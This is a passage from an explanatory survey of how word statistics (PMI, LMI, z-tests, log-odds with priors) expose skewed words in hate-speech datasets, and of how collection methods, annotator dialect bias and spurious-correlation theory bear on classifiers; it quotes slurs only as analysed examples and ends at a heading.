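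*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) used LMI to rank two-word phrases in two sets of tweets. The first combined the set that Waseem and Hovy collected with a later one by Waseem. Of its 19,697 tweets, 11% were labeled racist, 21% sexist and the rest neither. The second was the set that Davidson and colleagues collected with a hate-speech lexicon, this time with the hateful and offensive tweets kept in separate classes. The paper lists the 20 phrases with the highest LMI for each abusive class.

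Phrases with "islam" and "muslims" ranked high for racism, and phrases with "women", "feminism" and "sexist" ranked high for sexism. In the lexicon-based set, the top phrases for hate contained racist and homophobic slurs, and those for offensive language contained vulgar words for women. Mozafari and colleagues call all of this "stereotype bias", although most slurs, unlike "muslims", are real evidence of hate.

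Most of the phrases were linked to the same class in the tenth of the tweets that Mozafari and colleagues had set aside as a test set. Chance therefore can't explain most of the list, but an ordinary test also wouldn't reveal the problem, because a classifier that relies on "islam" as a sign of racism will score well if the word is linked to racism in the test tweets too.

LMI also measures something slightly different in each class. Hateful tweets make up 6% of the lexicon-based set, so a phrase's PMI with "hateful" can reach about 4. Offensive tweets make up 77%, which limits a phrase's PMI with "offensive" to about 0.4. A phrase can therefore get a high LMI for "offensive" only by being common, so the top phrases in that class are partly just the most frequent ones.

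The same pattern appears outside hate speech. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) ranked two-word phrases by LMI in datasets of true and fake news. The phrases most associated with fake news included "barack obama" in one dataset, and "bill gates" and "donald trump" in another. People wrote a lot of fake news about these men, but mentioning them doesn't make a story false.

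### Testing a word's abusive share against the base rate

*Competency Problems* uses a significance test instead. It asks how surprising a word's share would be if the word had nothing to do with the label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's posts that belong to the class, p₀ is the expected share (the base rate), and n is the number of posts containing the word. The denominator is how far p̂ typically deviates from p₀ by chance. For "idiot", p̂ is 65 percentage points above p₀ and the typical deviation is 2.1 points, so z is 30.6.

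*Competency Problems* sets p₀ to one divided by the number of labels, consistent with its claim that no single word should predict the label. Its main example has balanced labels, so this value is also the base rate. Abuse datasets are rarely balanced, so the base rate is the better choice for them.

For a given abusive share, z grows with the square root of the number of posts containing the word. "You" has a share of only 15%, but its z is 10.5 because it occurs in 4,000 posts. If it had occurred in 40 posts with the same share, z would be about 1. So a high z means the skew is almost certainly not due to chance, but the skew may still be small. In a very large dataset, nearly every common word will have a significant z, since few words are exactly equally common in all classes. *Competency Problems* found far fewer significant words in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in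 the whole set.

The formula is inaccurate for very rare words because it relies on an approximation that only holds for large n. The username's z of 6.0 would normally mean that chance alone would produce such a result about once in a billion times, but the true probability that four randomly chosen posts are all abusive is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A word that appears in only one post gets a z of 3 if that post is abusive, which would happen by chance for one in ten such words. An exact binomial calculation, or Fisher's exact test on the count table, avoids this error and is easy to compute.

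No version of the test accounts for copied text. The formula treats posts as independent, so if one person posts the same insult 50 times, it counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Removing duplicates first and counting a word only once per post both help. *Competency Problems* counts every appearance of a word, which makes little difference for short sentences but could matter for a comment that repeats one word a hundred times.

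### The log-odds ratio with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues wanted to find the words that distinguished Democratic from Republican senators in debates on abortion in 1999 and 2000. They first tried simple measures. The difference between the two parties' word frequencies favored common words, putting "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one. The log-odds ratio, which compares frequencies by dividing them, favored rare words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". Both problems arose because the measures ignored random variation.

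Their solution compares the log-odds ratio with its own margin of error and also adds outside knowledge about how common each word normally is. Applied to abuse, it starts from these counts:

- y₁ and y₂ are the number of times the word occurs in abusive and in harmless posts.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total number of words in abusive and in harmless posts.
- α is a number of imaginary occurrences of the word, added to both classes.
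- α₀ is the sum of α over the whole vocabulary.

The log-odds ratio is then

δ = ln [(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln [(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

and its z-score is

z = δ ÷ √(1 ÷ (y₁ + α) + 1 ÷ (y₂ + α))

The imaginary occurrences form a Dirichlet prior, which represents what one assumes before seeing the data. If α is the same small number for every word, the prior is uninformative and mainly prevents division by zero when a word is missing from one class. In an informative prior, α is proportional to the word's frequency in a large background collection. Adding the same number to a word's count in both classes makes them look more alike, so the word needs more evidence to stand out.

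If every post in the invented dataset is 20 words long, the abusive posts have 20,000 words in total and the harmless ones 180,000. The table compares a simple correction, which adds 0.5 to each count, with an informative prior of 20,000 imaginary words distributed like the words in the whole dataset.

| Word | δ, with 0.5 added | z, with 0.5 added | z, with informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a username | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
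| idiot | 3.3 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| muslim | 2.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| you | 0.5 | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The username has the highest log-odds ratio but the lowest z-score, so ranking by z-score puts it last without a minimum count. The informative prior reduces the score of "you" by about a quarter and that of "idiot" by about an eighth. In the Senate speeches, the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20 and brought in words such as "infant" and "brutal".

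The size of the prior is a matter of judgment. If it were ten times as large in this example, the z-score of "you" would fall to 3.9 and that of "muslim" to 6.4. Monroe and colleagues found that their prior had almost no effect on topics with a lot of speech but overwhelmed the data on topics with very little. This is reasonable, but a prior that suits a collection of millions of posts could hide real differences in an abuse dataset of a few thousand.

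The method is still in common use. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses the uninformative version to compare two sets of texts about AI agents. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* applied the informative version to 73 million tweets from seven countries, which Perspective had labeled toxic or non-toxic. Because the labels came from Perspective, the researchers didn't need its training data. The top-ranked words were mostly profanities common in every country. Finding words particular to each country required a second test, which left between 260 and 666 words per country.

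### Why no ranking separates "idiot" from "muslim"

The statistics put the four invented words in different orders:

| Statistic | Order, highest first |
|---|---|
| PMI | username, idiot, muslim, you |
| LMI | idiot, you, muslim, username |
| z against the base rate | idiot, muslim, you, username |
| Log-odds z with prior | idiot, muslim, you, username |

Every statistic ranks "idiot" above "muslim", but only because the example gives "idiot" higher counts. If "muslim" had been in 200 posts, 150 of them abusive, the two words would have had the same score under every statistic, except that scores using the informative prior could differ slightly if the prior came from another collection. The formulas use only counts, so they cannot show that "idiot" signals abuse and "muslim" does not.

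Restaurant reviews have the same problem. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* describes how the informative-prior method compared one-star with five-star reviews in a set of 900,000 from Yelp. The words most typical of one-star reviews included "rude", "awful" and "bland", but also "manager", "waitress" and "minutes". The result is correct, since angry customers do write about managers. But a program that marked down every review containing "manager" would make the same mistake as a classifier that flags text for containing "muslim".

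In the tweets from India, the list contained both "muslims" and "presstitutes", a slur for journalists. A better statistic can remove words that are on such a list by accident, but someone still has to decide which of the remaining words a classifier should be allowed to use.

### Where to cut the list

Each of these statistics scores every word in the vocabulary, so researchers also have to choose a cutoff for the list. Monroe and colleagues show that a word unrelated to the label has a 2.5% probability of exceeding the usual significance cutoff, a z-score of 1.96, by chance. In a vocabulary of 28,000 words, about the size of SNLI's, that would produce around 700 false discoveries even if no word were related to the label.

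*Competency Problems* handles this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error probability by the number of tests. For an overall probability of 1% and 28,000 words, each word's probability must be below about 1 in 2.8 million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 5. With an exact test and a base rate of 10%, a word that occurs only in abusive posts must appear in at least seven of them to qualify. In the merged tweets, where the base rate is 83%, it would have to appear in at least 81.

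The correction works well against accidents but can also remove identity terms. The estimated counts for the Wikipedia comments give the following z-scores against the base rate of 9.6%:

| Term | z | Above 1.96? | Above 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 41 | yes | yes |
| homosexual | 16 | yes | yes |
| queer | 11 | yes | yes |
| muslim | 3.8 | yes | no |
| lesbian | 3.4 | yes | no |
| white | 2.7 | yes | no |
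| black | 1.5 | no | no |

This is much better than SOAC, which clearly lists only "gay", but the strict cutoff still misses "muslim", which occurred in only about 130 comments. For someone looking for words to check by hand, missing "muslim" is worse than reading past some words listed by chance. The strict cutoff makes more sense in a paper claiming that a particular word is skewed.

Repeating the count on other data can also remove words that are skewed by chance. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) compares the phrases with the highest LMI in the training data with those in a separate development set. In FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, "did not" and "is only" were strongly linked to false claims in both sets. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two different benchmarks, so a word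 has to be skewed in both to rank high. This rule would be useful for abuse datasets collected in different ways. Comparing two parts of the same dataset would not filter out words skewed by its collection method, because they would be skewed in both parts.

Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero. In speeches on abortion, it left only a few prominent words, among them "kill" and "baby" for Republicans and "woman" and "decision" for Democrats. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties should not differ, it found almost nothing. The list therefore ends where the differences become zero, but its length depends on a setting that someone has to choose, and the computation is harder. For the simpler methods, Monroe and colleagues concede that it is unclear where to draw the line between words that matter and words that don't.

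A sensible approach is to rank words by the log-odds z-score, or by an exact test against the base rate, and also require a minimum skew ratio, such as 1.5 or 2. The ranking keeps rare words from placing high on little evidence, and the minimum ratio removes common words that are only slightly skewed. The choice of ratio is still arbitrary, and even 1.5 would exclude "black" in the Wikipedia comments.

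### Words, phrases and pieces of words

All of these statistics work on any unit of text that can be counted. Badjatiya and colleagues say that SOAC and SPCPD would also work on phrases, but they used single words to save computing time. Phrases keep some context, such as the difference between "Muslim neighbors" and "muslim invasion", which a count of "muslim" combines. However, each phrase is rarer than the words in it, so there is less evidence for each one, and there are many more phrases to test.

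*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), which compares how language models and mental health professionals explain diagnoses, tried the log-odds method on units of one to three words. Single words, with very common function words removed, were the most informative. The collection of explanations was small, so longer phrases were probably too rare to be useful.

Removing function words risks losing informative ones. Monroe and colleagues object that a standard list of words to ignore would have removed "her", which was politically important in the abortion debate. In abuse detection, such a list would remove "you", which often distinguishes insulting someone from talking about an insult.

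How the text is prepared also affects the counts. Monroe and colleagues reduced words to their stems, which combines "baby" with "babies" and strengthens the evidence for rare words. Stemming would also combine "blacks", which almost always refers to people, with "black", which is often just a color. Mozafari and colleagues removed usernames, so their lists could not have included a skewed account handle. They also split hashtags into words, so a tweet with "#notsexist" counted as a use of "sexist", which may partly explain why that word ranked so high for sexism.

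Many classifiers, however, don't work with whole words. BERT, the language model that Mozafari and colleagues trained on these tweets, splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces and learns from those. A rare surname might share a piece with a slur, and the classifier could then associate the name with abuse even if it never appeared in an abusive post. Counting whole words would miss this. Counting the pieces would match what the classifier learned from, but a list of word fragments is hard to judge.

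## What do skewed words reveal about how the data were collected and labelled?

Skewed words are also evidence about the dataset they come from. If the words most typical of its abusive posts are insults, the posts probably cover many kinds of abuse. If the typical words are "commentator" and "football", the people who built the dataset probably looked for abuse in one place. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) used this difference in *Detection of Abusive Language* to explain why classifiers did suspiciously well on one popular dataset.

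### Insults in one dataset, football in another

Wiegand and colleagues compared two Twitter datasets, so the platform can't explain the difference. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, collected about 130,000 tweets by searching for 17 terms and labelled more than 16,000 of them as racist, sexist or neither. Founta and colleagues drew most of their tweets at random and had crowdworkers sort them into hateful, abusive, spam and normal. Wiegand and colleagues merged the abusive labels in each dataset into one class and ranked the words by PMI, the logarithm of the skew ratio.

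| Dataset | Ten words with the highest PMI, highest first |
|---|---|
| Mostly random tweets | bitch, the n-word spelled "-as", motherfucker, fucking, the n-word spelled "-a", idiot, asshole, fuck, fuckin, pussy |
| Tweets from the 17 search terms | commentator, comedian, football, announcer, pedophile, mankind, sexist, sport, outlaw, driver |

Several of the words from Waseem and Hovy's tweets come from arguments about women in sports, especially whether women should commentate on football. The labels may well be correct, since a tweet saying that women shouldn't announce games is sexist. But the search missed most ordinary tweets about football, as in the earlier "mosque" example.

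Two other datasets built around chosen topics had the same problem. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, more than five times the base rate of 14%. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also among the words most predictive of abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In the other, a set of Facebook comments, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse.

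The ranking method affects how visible this is. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* (Wich, Eder and colleagues, 2021) also lists the top PMI words for Waseem and Hovy's tweets, but its list for the sexist tweets starts with "sexist", "women", "kat" and "girls" and includes nothing about football. The paper's ranking probably gives some weight to frequency, because "like" is in the top ten for seven of the eight abusive classes listed, which would be strange for plain PMI.

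According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, most of the sexist tweets concern an Australian TV show, and "kat" is probably the name of a contestant. Football was presumably a smaller topic than the show, but nearly every tweet about it was sexist, so the word has a high PMI.

### Testing the effect of "football"

To see what a classifier learns from such data, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most about 5% were. Even if the classifier caught all 25 abusive tweets, it also flagged 325 of the 475 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 68%.

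This is the best evidence in the study because it measures errors on ordinary tweets. However, the study had no comparison group of random tweets without the two words. A classifier trained on data in which 35% of the tweets are abusive may flag too many tweets in general, so "football" and "sport" might not account for all the errors.

In a second experiment, they deleted some words from the dataset, then trained and tested a classifier on what was left. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are abusive, with recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags:

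F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't score well by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. Wiegand and colleagues used macro F1, which gives the abusive and harmless classes equal weight, and reported it on a scale of 0 to 100. A classifier that labelled every tweet in this dataset harmless would be right 65% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 39.

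| Words removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.91 | 80.08 | 80.49 |
| the 17 search terms | 76.65 | 76.02 | 76.33 |
| 25 topic words | 75.07 | 74.41 | 74.72 |

The researchers picked the 25 topic words by hand from the 100 words with the highest PMI, choosing those that seemed unrelated to abuse. Removing them lowered performance by almost 6 points, although they made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The full effect of the bias is probably larger, because more such words must appear further down the list.

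The football test suggests that the F1 points lost after deleting the words came from a shortcut that works only on this dataset. The drop in F1 alone doesn't show that the words were bias-prone, because deleting 25 common insults would lower the score too.

### How search terms affect the counts

The search terms were skewed in both directions. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was more common in abusive tweets and "gamergate" in harmless ones. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found similar traces in the tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues collected with a hate-speech lexicon. A logistic regression trained on those tweets gave negative weights to "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", lexicon terms that people mostly use harmlessly.

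A search can also hide skew. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted the tweets containing at least one word from a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities. The table combines hateful tweets with merely offensive or abusive ones, and the skew ratios are calculated from the published counts.

| | Mostly random tweets | Lexicon-based tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a listed word | 32% | 99% |
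| Abusive share of those tweets | 83% | 84% |
| Base rate | 32% | 83% |
| Skew ratio | 2.6 | 1.0 |

In both datasets, a tweet with a listed word is abusive about 83% of the time. But nearly every tweet in the lexicon-based set has such a word, so having one barely helps predict the label. Individual words can still be skewed, as "charlie" is, but only relative to other tweets that matched the search. The dataset has no information about how people tweet without these words.

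### A few authors wrote most of the abuse

A few accounts wrote most of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, another flaw that a list of words doesn't show directly. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 1,915 racist tweets, about 99% of all the racist tweets. Any word this person often used will look typical of racism. The significance tests in the previous section would also greatly overstate the significance of these words, since they treat the 1,915 tweets as independent.

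Some researchers had improved their scores on this dataset by giving the classifier the author of each tweet. Wiegand and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work in practice, where abuse comes from many more people.

Wich and colleagues looked for the same problem in three other English datasets and didn't find it. But they could only check users whose tweets were still online, and between 37% and 58% of the tweets in the English datasets they checked had disappeared. Abusive tweets disappear more often than others, so they could have missed a prolific abuser.

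### Scores on other datasets

A shortcut that works on only one dataset should fail on others. Wiegand and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The table shows four of the six datasets, with averages calculated from their results.

| Training data | F1 on the same dataset | Best F1 on another | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
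| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Mostly random tweets | 87.3 | 84.7 | 69.4 |
| Tweets from the 17 search terms | 80.5 | 61.7 | 58.4 |
| Facebook comments | 70.4 | 69.3 | 62.6 |

The classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and on mostly random tweets did almost as well on each other's data as on their own, even though the platforms are very different. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets never scored above 62 on other datasets. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that its high score on its own data was caused by bias in that data.

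That is convincing for this dataset, but the size of the drop isn't a good measure of word bias in general. The classifier trained on Facebook comments had the smallest average drop, about 8 points, despite the Arabic names. The datasets also differ in platform, definition of abuse and difficulty, which could affect the drop too. Yin and Zubiaga report that macro F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points when researchers test a classifier on a different dataset.

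Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of sampling from that of the text source. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia comments and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. Some samples were random, while others contained only posts with a topic word such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They trained and tested a new classifier for each sample.

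| Source | Sampling | F1, abusive class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | by topic | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | random | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | by topic | 28.9 | 62.2 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the data source can matter more than the sampling strategy. They put the difference between the strategies at about 1%, which is too low. In their results, sampling by topic lowered F1 for the abusive class by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Macro F1, the average over both classes that Wiegand and colleagues used, fell by about 7 and 3 points. The conclusion still holds, because macro F1 differs by 13 to 16 points between sources.

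This doesn't contradict the football result. Razo and Kübler deliberately chose topic words that weren't abusive, and their samples kept the harmless posts containing them. Only 6% to 9% of the posts in these samples were abusive, compared with 35% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Razo and Kübler also didn't test their classifiers on posts from elsewhere, where a shortcut would have caused errors.

Razo and Kübler's study weakens Wiegand and colleagues' claim about how much abuse is explicit, because the word list behind it was much too broad. Wiegand and colleagues called an abusive post explicit if it contained any of the 2,989 entries in a list of abusive words. By this measure, 76% of the abuse in the mostly random tweets was explicit, but only 44% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. This difference could help explain the two PMI lists, since topic words stand out more when there are few insults.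 But Razo and Kübler found at least one of the listed words in 77% of the harmless comments in their random Wikipedia sample. A list of 151 words that they had checked by hand matched only 15% of those comments.

### African-American English and the labels

The PMI list for the mostly random tweets consists of swear words and insults, as expected for abusive language. However, two of its top five entries are forms of the n-word ending in "-a", which African-Americans often use among themselves without hostility. Some tweets containing these words may have been wrongly labelled as abusive.

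Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English, using a model trained on census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The more a tweet resembled this dialect, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive or abusive. The dialect estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in tweets collected using a lexicon, and 0.35 with "abusive" in tweets collected mostly at random.

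Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The table gives the share of tweets that they wrongly put in the "offensive" or "abusive" class:

| Training data | Wrong label | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon-based tweets | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Mostly random tweets | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The real gap may be even larger, because these rates measure errors against the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's mistake wasn't counted.

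*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports a similar test on a much larger collection of tweets without abuse labels. A classifier trained on the lexicon-based data labelled 17.3% of tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the mostly random data labelled 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive, respectively.

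Because the tweets had no labels, these differences could partly reflect how often each group swears. The n-word spelled with "-a" was fifteen times as common in the African-American English tweets. The researchers therefore compared tweets that contained the same word. Among those with "bitch", the classifier trained on mostly random tweets labelled 7.4% of the African-American English tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the others. Among those with the n-word, the rate was slightly lower for the African-American English tweets, at 91% compared with 93%. So the two words explain some but not all of the differences.

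Data collection also contributes to the skew. The hate-speech lexicon used to search Twitter had thousands of terms, but some that are common in African-American English appeared more often than the rest. The search therefore returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect for annotators to label.

Sap and colleagues tested the annotators' part in this directly by having crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets, with different workers in each of three groups. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African-American English could offend anyone, workers answered yes 42.5% of the time if they saw only the tweet, 33.1% if they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% if they also saw the likely race.

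This shows that the label depends partly on information that isn't in the text. It doesn't show which label is right, because the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why counts can't detect wrong labels

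Word counts are based on the labels, so they can't show whether the labels are correct. Suppose 1,000 tweets contain a certain word and annotators label 600 of them abusive. All 600 might be abusive, or only 200 might be, and the annotators misjudged 400 of the other 800. In both cases a is 600 and b is 400, so PMI and all the other statistics in the previous section are the same. To tell the cases apart, someone has to reread the tweets, preferably someone who knows the dialect.

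The right fix depends on whether a word is skewed because of how the tweets were collected or how they were labelled. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that mention football, because few of them will be sexist. This works if annotators label the new tweets correctly, but if they tend to misjudge a word, they would mislabel new tweets containing it too.

Dialect bias also isn't limited to a few words. Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations leaving out all tweets with one word at a time. Almost all the correlations barely changed. The main exception was the "hateful" label in the mostly random data. Its correlation with the dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the n-word spelled with "-a", but the correlation for "abusive" rose slightly. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic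 Modeling*, grouped the words of the same dataset into topics. They found that some topics were both disproportionately common in African-American English and disproportionately labelled abusive.

Individual annotators' decisions could show whether some annotators judge certain words more harshly than others do. But only one of the eleven English and Arabic datasets that Wich and colleagues examined included these decisions.

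### Publishing the most skewed words

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, propose that anyone who releases a dataset should also publish its most skewed words. Their "artifacts statement" has three parts:

- at least ten of the top words for each class of interest
- the definition of each class
- the method of ranking, including how the researchers cleaned the text and removed duplicates

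Copied posts inflate a word's counts. Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates from Founta and colleagues' tweets, some of which had more than 100 copies.

The skewed words also depend on how the class is defined. For the same dataset, Ramponi and Tonelli looked only at the hateful tweets and left out the much larger "abusive" class. Their top ten words included "trump", "people", the retweet marker "rt" and the placeholder for usernames. None of these are in Wiegand and colleagues' list, probably because profanity from the abusive tweets ranked higher. Even a mostly random sample can therefore have skewed words that are unrelated to hate.

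The proposal takes little work to follow, because Ramponi and Tonelli released a Python package, lexartifacts, that calculates and reports the words. Waseem and Hovy had already published a similar list, a dictionary of the most indicative words in their data.

Still, the statement doesn't seem to be widely used. The checklist in *ParsCN* (2026), which presents a Persian dataset of responses to hate speech, includes questions about whether the authors describe possible artifacts in the data and whether they created a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset, but it doesn't request a list of words. In related work, *Anatomy of Data Repositories for the Analysis and Detection of Toxicity* (Moreira, Gibrim and colleagues, 2026) profiled the vocabulary of six Brazilian Portuguese datasets and tested classifiers across them, but this was an analysis of existing datasets, not documentation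 from their creators.

*Data Checklist* (2024) proposes tests that a dataset can pass or fail. In the lexicon-based tweets, profanity contains almost all of the information that a model can use to predict the label. One test would check that profanity helps to predict some hate speech, and another would check that it isn't enough to predict all of it. Using both avoids treating every swear word as a flaw, though someone still has to decide which words to test.

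A list of words can also miss bias in sentence structure. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) studies a dataset whose creators collected every sentence using a single grammatical pattern. A classifier could learn to rely on that pattern even if no individual word were skewed.

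## Can one word's correlation with abuse be legitimate evidence?

Few people would defend a classifier that treats "football" as a sign of abuse. "Idiot" is a harder case because people mostly use it to insult others. But they also write "I was an idiot to forget my keys", and a reader can tell the difference without knowing how often the word occurs in abuse. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should use a word's correlation with abuse at all.

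### Competency problems

*Competency Problems*, the source of the z-test described earlier, takes the strictest position. It argues that in any task that requires understanding a whole text, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Its main example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A program that relies on "amazing" alone has learned about reviewers' habits rather than how to work out what a whole sentence means, as a competent reader does.

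A competency problem is a task in which no single word gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i

where y is the label and xᵢ means that the text contains word i. The value 0.5 assumes that the two labels are equally common. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the definition also works for unequal labels if it requires the label to be independent of each word. Every word would then have a skew ratio of 1.

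To explain why real datasets look different, the paper uses a model called rejection sampling. Someone draws posts from a source in which the word is uninformative. Whenever a post contains the word and is harmless, they discard it with probability r and draw another. All the abusive posts with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the harmless ones, so the abusive share rises from one half to

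1 ÷ (2 − r)

If a search misses 90% of the harmless posts about mosques, for example, 91% of the posts it finds about mosques will be abusive. Collecting more posts the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 91%.

The rejection sampling model suits datasets that researchers collected by searching for abuse, but it explains skew in other datasets less well. If Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were originally toxic only as often as comments overall, 92% of the harmless ones would have to be missing for the toxic share to reach 58%. It seems more likely that people on Wikipedia often used the word as an insult. The paper offers rejection sampling only as a rough description of the outcome.

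It also concedes that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to label real reviews accurately, and a mistake only if the goal is a machine that understands language. Content moderation is closer to the first goal. In the invented dataset used earlier to compare statistics, 150 of the 200 posts with "idiot" were abusive. Making the word uninformative would take about 1,500 more harmless posts containing it. A classifier trained on the result would treat "idiot" as no more suspicious than any other word, which would be wrong on the platform the posts came from.

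The strict view is more convincing when a site uses a classifier on a community unlike the one in the training data. Friends in a gaming chat may often call each other idiots, and a classifier that learned the word from arguments on Wikipedia would flag them.

### Words that predict the label without affecting it

Eisenstein separates two properties that the strict view combines. A word is informative if it helps to predict the label. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if replacing the word never changes the correct label. Knowing whether one property holds does not tell us whether the other does. Eisenstein shows this with sentences made of a food, a form of "to be" and an adjective.

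Suppose reviewers like pizza, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict whether a sentence is positive. But replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was great" leaves the sentence positive, so the word itself doesn't affect the label. Eisenstein considers correlations like this the ones worth removing.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the following four sentences are equally common:

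| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | positive |
| The pizza wasn't great | negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |

"Great", "disappointing", "was" and "wasn't" each occur in one positive and one negative sentence, so none of them is skewed, and SOAC, PMI or a z-test would find nothing. Yet changing the verb or the adjective always reverses the sentiment.

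People write "was great" far more often than "wasn't disappointing". If 90% of the positive sentences and 90% of the negative ones contain no negation, 90% of the sentences with "great" are positive, without any mistake in collecting or labelling the data. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be correlated with the label in realistic data. Skew is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Someone who knows the task has to decide which words shouldn't affect the label.

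Eisenstein also argues that this distinction matters in practice because word frequencies vary between sources much more than word meanings do. Reviewers in another source might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. This argument is weaker for abusive language, because some communities use a slur affectionately while outsiders use it to attack them.

By this test, the correct label depends on "you", although the word isn't an insult, because changing "you are an idiot" to "I am an idiot" makes the sentence harmless. This may be why SOAC's top words for the Wikipedia comments include "youre" and "yourself". Eisenstein notes that neither informativeness nor invariance gives a reason to prefer "great" to "wasn't" as evidence. By the same reasoning, calling "you" a bias and "idiot" a legitimate signal requires a further argument.

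### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, reply directly to the claim that a model should never rely on a single word. They use two probabilities from the study of causation. For a word w and the label "abusive", these are

PN = the probability that a text stops being abusive when another word replaces w, given that the text contains w and is abusive

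PS = the probability that a text becomes abusive when someone puts w into it, given that the text lacks w and is harmless

PN is the probability of necessity, and PS is the probability of sufficiency. Both concern the correct label rather than a classifier's prediction, and both are averages over many contexts. The replacement in PN can be any word that fits the context.

Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. Since context can cancel the effect of almost any word, nearly every word is spurious to some degree. They admit that this definition may be too strict and suggest treating words with a high PS as non-spurious in practice.

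Their more useful distinction is between low-PS words that have a low PN and those that have a high PN. A director's name in a film review has a low PN, so a model should ignore it as irrelevant. "Not" has a high PN because removing it often changes the correct label. A model therefore has to use "not", and goes wrong only if it ignores the words around it. That can happen because the training data links "not" too closely to one label, or because the model never learned how negation combines with other words.

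Their experiments support treating the two kinds of word differently. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gradually erased one of two features from the models' internal representations. The first was a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data. The second was the word overlap between the two sentences, which matters for the correct answer but doesn't determine it. Erasing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but erasing the overlap caused a large drop on the examples they tested, where the usual link between the feature and the label didn't hold.

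Measuring whether a model relies too much on a necessary feature is hard. In two tests, Joshi and colleagues used sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence didn't follow from the first. The same model got 94% right in one test and 56% in the other. The harder test also contained grammar that was rare in the training data, so overlap may not have caused all the errors. A test of "idiot" would have the same problem, because turning an abusive sentence into a harmless one that still contains "idiot" requires changing other words, and those changes may cause the classifier's errors.

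### A slur, an insult and the name of a group

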